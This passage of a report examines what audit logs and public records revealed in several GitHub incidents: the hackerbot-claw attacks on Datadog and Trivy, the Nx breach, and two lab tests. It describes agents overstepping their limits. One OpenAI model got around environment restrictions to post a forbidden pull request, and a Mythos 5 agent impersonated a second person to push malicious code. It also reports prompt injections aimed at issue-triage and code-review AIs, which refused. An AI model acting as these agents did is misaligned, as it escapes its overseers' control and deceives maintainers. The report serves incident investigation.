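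An outsider could learn less. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) worked from the public build log, which had a gap of about two and a half minutes after an error message. Sharma correctly took the gap as a sign that the attacker's command had run, but doesn't mention the pushed branch. Such signs were hard to count across the whole campaign. Sharma puts the number of projects where the attacker's code ran at at least four in one part of the post and at least six in another.

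Two hours after the first pull request, the same account opened two issues in another Datadog repository, each containing instructions for the AI system that sorts Datadog's new issues. The first was to relabel every open issue, and the second was to edit the file that assigns code reviewers. To find out how the model had responded, the team used the output of the workflow runs, which recorded the AI system's session, rather than the audit log. The model had rejected the instructions both times.

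GitHub later removed the `hackerbot-claw` account, but its API still returned the account's activity when Hamsen and colleagues wrote their report. They counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments in nine repositories, two more than Sharma had listed. Investigators should save such activity before the events expire.

### The emptied Trivy repository

The damage to Trivy was much worse. Trivy is a widely used program from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. In *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, Robert describes discovering the attack on 1 March 2026, when a routine installation failed. The project's GitHub page showed an empty repository because someone had made the real one private, renamed it `private-trivy` and put an empty one in its place. All releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 were gone.

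Outsiders could not easily tell who had done this. Robert first suspected maintenance or a defensive step by Aqua Security, and Sharma initially thought the company had probably made the repository private to contain the attack. The pull requests and workflow history had disappeared with the repository, so Sharma had to use a cached Google search result. It listed a commit pushed by `aqua-bot`, an Aqua Security service account, in a workflow run whose actor was `hackerbot-claw`.

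The maintainers could open the audit log. Their timeline, as Robert reproduces it, includes these events:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February, 00:18 | A different account opens a pull request and closes it almost immediately |
| 27 February, 12:01 | Unauthorized API activity begins with a stolen personal access token |
| 28 February, 03:17 | `hackerbot-claw` opens and closes a pull request |
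| 1 March, 00:14 | A script deletes the releases |
| 1 March, 00:27 | The attacker renames the repository and pushes an empty one in its place |

API activity showed that the stolen token had already been in use for more than 15 hours before the workflow run to which Sharma had traced its theft. A pull request from `hackerbot-claw` had started that run at 03:28 on 28 February. The attacker had probably obtained the token earlier, through the first pull request, which outsiders had overlooked.

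That pull request came from an account named `MegaGame10418`. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* quotes Trivy's lead maintainer, who concluded from the audit log that the pull request's creator and `hackerbot-claw` were "likely the same attacker". The maintainers based this on the country code, the user agent and the token's hash. The hash is probably the strongest clue, though it would also match if one attacker had passed the token to another.

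GitHub seems to have deleted the account and its pull request, but BoostSecurity still found the malicious commit. When the real repository became private, it left its fork network, and GitHub made a surviving fork, `fossabot/trivy`, the new root, where the commit was available.

#### What the log left open

The published log evidence doesn't prove that an agent did the work. `hackerbot-claw` was a user account, and the best-known evidence that an agent ran it is the account's own description. BoostSecurity identifies the agent as OpenClaw but doesn't explain how it knows. Robert's statement that no human carried out the attack is therefore much less certain than the timeline. A person could also have written the script that deleted the releases.

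The attacker's own version of events is unreliable too. At 03:47 on 28 February, someone used the stolen token to push a message to the project's README file, claiming to have revoked the token. About 20 hours later, the script deleted the releases, and the maintainers say it also used a stolen token. Either the claim was false or the attacker had another token.

After the maintainers' investigation, Aqua Security still had not said which of its other repositories the token could reach. The maintainers had also checked deployments of Trivy's download site only back to December, although the weakness in the workflow had existed since October 2025. The organization log's 180-day retention limit should have covered October, so it doesn't explain why they went back no further.

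The maintainers restored the repository from a clean copy on the evening of 1 March. They found no changes to the source code, and anyone with an older clone could check this by comparing commit IDs. Git doesn't store release files, so once these were deleted, nobody could independently compare them with later copies, and users asked GitHub for its API logs. The project also lost about 25,000 stars, and its open pull requests ended up attached to another repository.

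#### The second attack on Trivy

On 19 March 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and moved the tags of `trivy-action`, which runs Trivy inside other projects' workflows, to malicious commits. According to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later*, it is highly likely that this attacker used the token stolen in February. Spam accounts credited the attack to a group called "teampcp", so it may not have been an agent's work. Even so, investigators could again compare public records with the audit log.

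In *Trivy Compromised a Second Time*, Sharma (2026) built a timeline largely from GitHub's public events feed. The feed recorded the account and time of three tag deletions, including two by maintainers who were cleaning up. Five more tags had disappeared from a related repository, `setup-trivy`, without any visible deletion events. Sharma's list of evidence doesn't establish whether the attacker or the maintainers deleted them.

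Sharma dated the attack on `trivy-action` and `setup-trivy` to about 18:45 UTC. Trivy's security advisory, which Mondoo reproduces, used about 17:43, the time of the earliest suspicious activity in the maintainers' audit log. Projects that ran either component between those two times would have wrongly considered themselves safe if they had relied on Sharma's time.

During the attack, someone also deleted the discussion in which the maintainers had disclosed the February incident. One user thought the attacker had probably deleted it to slow down the response. That user had already copied technical details of the new attack from the discussion and posted them elsewhere, and Robert's article still has the timeline from February. Investigators who share findings on the affected platform should keep a copy elsewhere.

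The maintainers could restore the old content of most `trivy-action` tags but not their names. According to a copy of the advisory at GCVE, GitHub treated the tags as immutable releases after the attacker's force push, so nobody could reuse their names once the maintainers had deleted them. The maintainers published replacements with a "v" in front of the names, but three were still missing at that point. A workflow that used an old name would have failed until someone edited it.

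### Private repositories made public after the Nx attack

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool installed about six million times a week. The malware searched developers' machines for passwords and keys, then posted what it found to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. On 28 August, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make many of the victims' private repositories public, the same change as act (d).

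The malware tried to use AI tools on the victims' machines, such as Claude and Gemini, to search for credentials. GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked secrets, found that the malware targeted AI tools on 366 systems but got the file it had asked for on only 95. GitGuardian thinks the attackers very likely used only GitHub's API to make the repositories public. So the AI tools may have helped find credentials, but they probably didn't change any repository's visibility.

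#### The Nx team's investigation

The attackers had also created a branch in the Nx repository, started the project's publishing workflow from it, and then deleted branches and workflow runs to hide their actions.

Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity* that the team knew the malicious packages hadn't come from the project's own pipeline because they lacked the signed statement of origin that the pipeline adds. The team then worked backwards from the stolen publishing token. Strumpflohner calls some of the help from outsiders "instrumental" but doesn't mention the GitHub audit log. If the attackers deleted the workflow runs through the API, the log should have contained entries for those deletions.

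#### Counting the exposed repositories

GitGuardian used GitHub's public events to estimate the damage to other people's repositories. GitHub creates a `PublicEvent` when a repository becomes public, and GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories made public under names beginning with `s1ngularity-repository-`, the prefix the attackers had given them. It inferred from the repository IDs that the attackers had renamed existing repositories before exposing them.

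The security company Wiz counted far fewer repositories, just over 6,700, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 6,700 Private Repositories Made Public in Nx Supply Chain Attack*. It is unclear why the two counts differ by about 4,000. An organization owner could use the `repo.access` and `repo.rename` entries to identify all of its affected repositories, but an outside company can't add up thousands of private logs. GitHub could probably produce an exact figure.

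GitGuardian found working secrets in the exposed repositories, 11,168 in all, and sent 482 emails to warn developers.

#### What individual victims could check

The repositories where the malware had posted stolen credentials were the most visible evidence for victims, but they soon disappeared. GitHub made the first-phase repositories private at 09:05 UTC on 27 August, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*, and GitHub seems to have deleted many of them. GitGuardian's archive listed 1,346 such repositories when GitHub displayed about ten.

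So a developer who saw nothing unusual on their profile could still have been a victim. The Nx advisory, as reproduced by CIRCL, told users to search their security log for `repo.create` entries with the suspicious name. Those entries would have expired by December. The advisory also recommended replacing all credentials as a precaution, a step that doesn't depend on any log.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

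In the last two cases, the organization running the agent also investigated it. Its main advantage was knowing what it had told the agent to do.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a pull request on GitHub. It spent about an hour looking for a way around the restrictions on its environment, then opened pull request 287 in the contest's public repository.

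On GitHub, the pull request would have looked like any other contribution to the contest. Nothing in a pull request's record shows that the person running the agent had forbidden it. OpenAI says it was monitoring the model's use, but it doesn't mention GitHub's logs, explain exactly how it noticed the pull request, or identify the account or credential the model used.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it, and closing it did not remove its contents. Six later record submissions cited its method. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 made one of them, so a second AI system had reused the first one's work.

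AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported a more serious attempt, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. This was the worst case AISI found after running agents on a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted on the live internet without permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its safeguards turned off, took the other two.

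The agent created a GitHub account and opened a pull request. It then created a second account, posed as another person and endorsed its own code, according to AISI's fuller description, which Willison quotes. The project didn't accept the code, and AISI knows of no real harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The project's maintainer would have seen two accounts that seemed to belong to different people. The project's audit log could not have connected them, because it records actions within the project's organization, not who creates accounts. AISI could attribute both accounts to one agent, presumably from its records of the run. Even with those records, AISI remains uncertain how far the model recognized it was dealing with real people.

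### Which records answered the main questions

| Case | Main question | Record that answered it | Role of GitHub's audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog | What did the attacker change? | Audit log, together with the organization's rules | Large |
| Trivy, February 2026 | When did the attacker start using the token? | Audit log | Decisive |
| Nx | How many private repositories became public? | Public events, which gave only an estimate | Victims could check their own accounts |
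| OpenAI | Did the model have permission to open the pull request? | OpenAI's instructions to the model | Not mentioned |
| AISI | Did one agent control both accounts? | Probably AISI's records of the run | Not mentioned |

The audit log was central in two of the five cases. In the February attack on Trivy, it was most useful for establishing the order of events and linking actions to the same token. Public records had led Sharma to the wrong pull request, and in March the start time inferred from them was about an hour too late. An investigator without access to the log can therefore conclude only that an attack began no later than its first public sign.

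As in the two tests, a record of an AI system's session showed what the log couldn't. Sharma describes another of `hackerbot-claw`'s targets, `ambient-code/platform`, where the attacker tried to make an AI code reviewer change a file and approve a pull request. The ordinary build log hid the reviewer's output, but the workflow's summary contained its reasoning and all 14 of its tool calls, so Sharma could establish that the reviewer had refused. Nobody has published a comparable record for `hackerbot-claw` itself, so its reasons for choosing a target or deleting a release are unknown.

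Copies of the repositories were more useful for recovering content than for answering the main question. None of the investigators says a local clone answered it. Trivy's maintainers had a clean copy of the repository, though Robert doesn't say where it came from, and BoostSecurity got the attacker's commit from a surviving fork.

In a talk at the Black Hat Europe conference, McCarthy (2025) recommended also treating deleted users, deleted forks and missing workflow runs as evidence. In the Trivy case, both the user `MegaGame10418` and its pull request had disappeared, and BoostSecurity noted that usually only GitHub's staff delete both, after verifying malicious activity. Other disappearances were harder to interpret. In February, outsiders mistook the attacker's work for the company's, and either of them could have removed the tags that went missing in March. McCarthy also warned that GitHub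 doesn't log every event publicly and that outside archives have gaps.

### Why these cases are not typical

All five cases became public partly because they involved public repositories. Outsiders could notice the empty Trivy page and save copies of what disappeared. If an agent had emptied a private repository, investigators would have had no public feed to read and probably no fork on a stranger's account. These cases therefore make public events and outside researchers look more useful than they would be to most teams.

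The investigators were also unusually well equipped, with more resources than a small team would have in almost every respect. Datadog already had an automatic code check, a collection of push events and a security team on call. After the March attack, Aqua Security (2026) brought in the incident-response company Sygnia. OpenAI and AISI controlled the environments where their agents ran.

A third bias is that these cases are attacks and laboratory tests, while Dana's agent was doing an ordinary chore. A developer whose agent overwrites a branch may restore it from a colleague's clone in ten minutes and never write a report. A team that can't work out what happened has little to publish. Ordinary accidents could be easier to reconstruct than these cases, because nobody is trying to hide anything and the agent's session file may still be on the developer's machine. But they could also be harder,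 because the agent uses its owner's account.

Five cases chosen in this way can't show what share of an agent's actions the platforms' logs would recover, especially since no outsider has a complete list of what `hackerbot-claw` did. A controlled test could measure that share. One team would have an agent make a known series of changes in a spare organization and keep the full session log. A second team, given only the platform's records, would try to list each change, when it happened, which account made it and what was there before. Comparing that list with the session log would give a score for each kind of change. Repeating the reconstruction after 7, 30 and 180 days would measure how quickly the evidence disappears.
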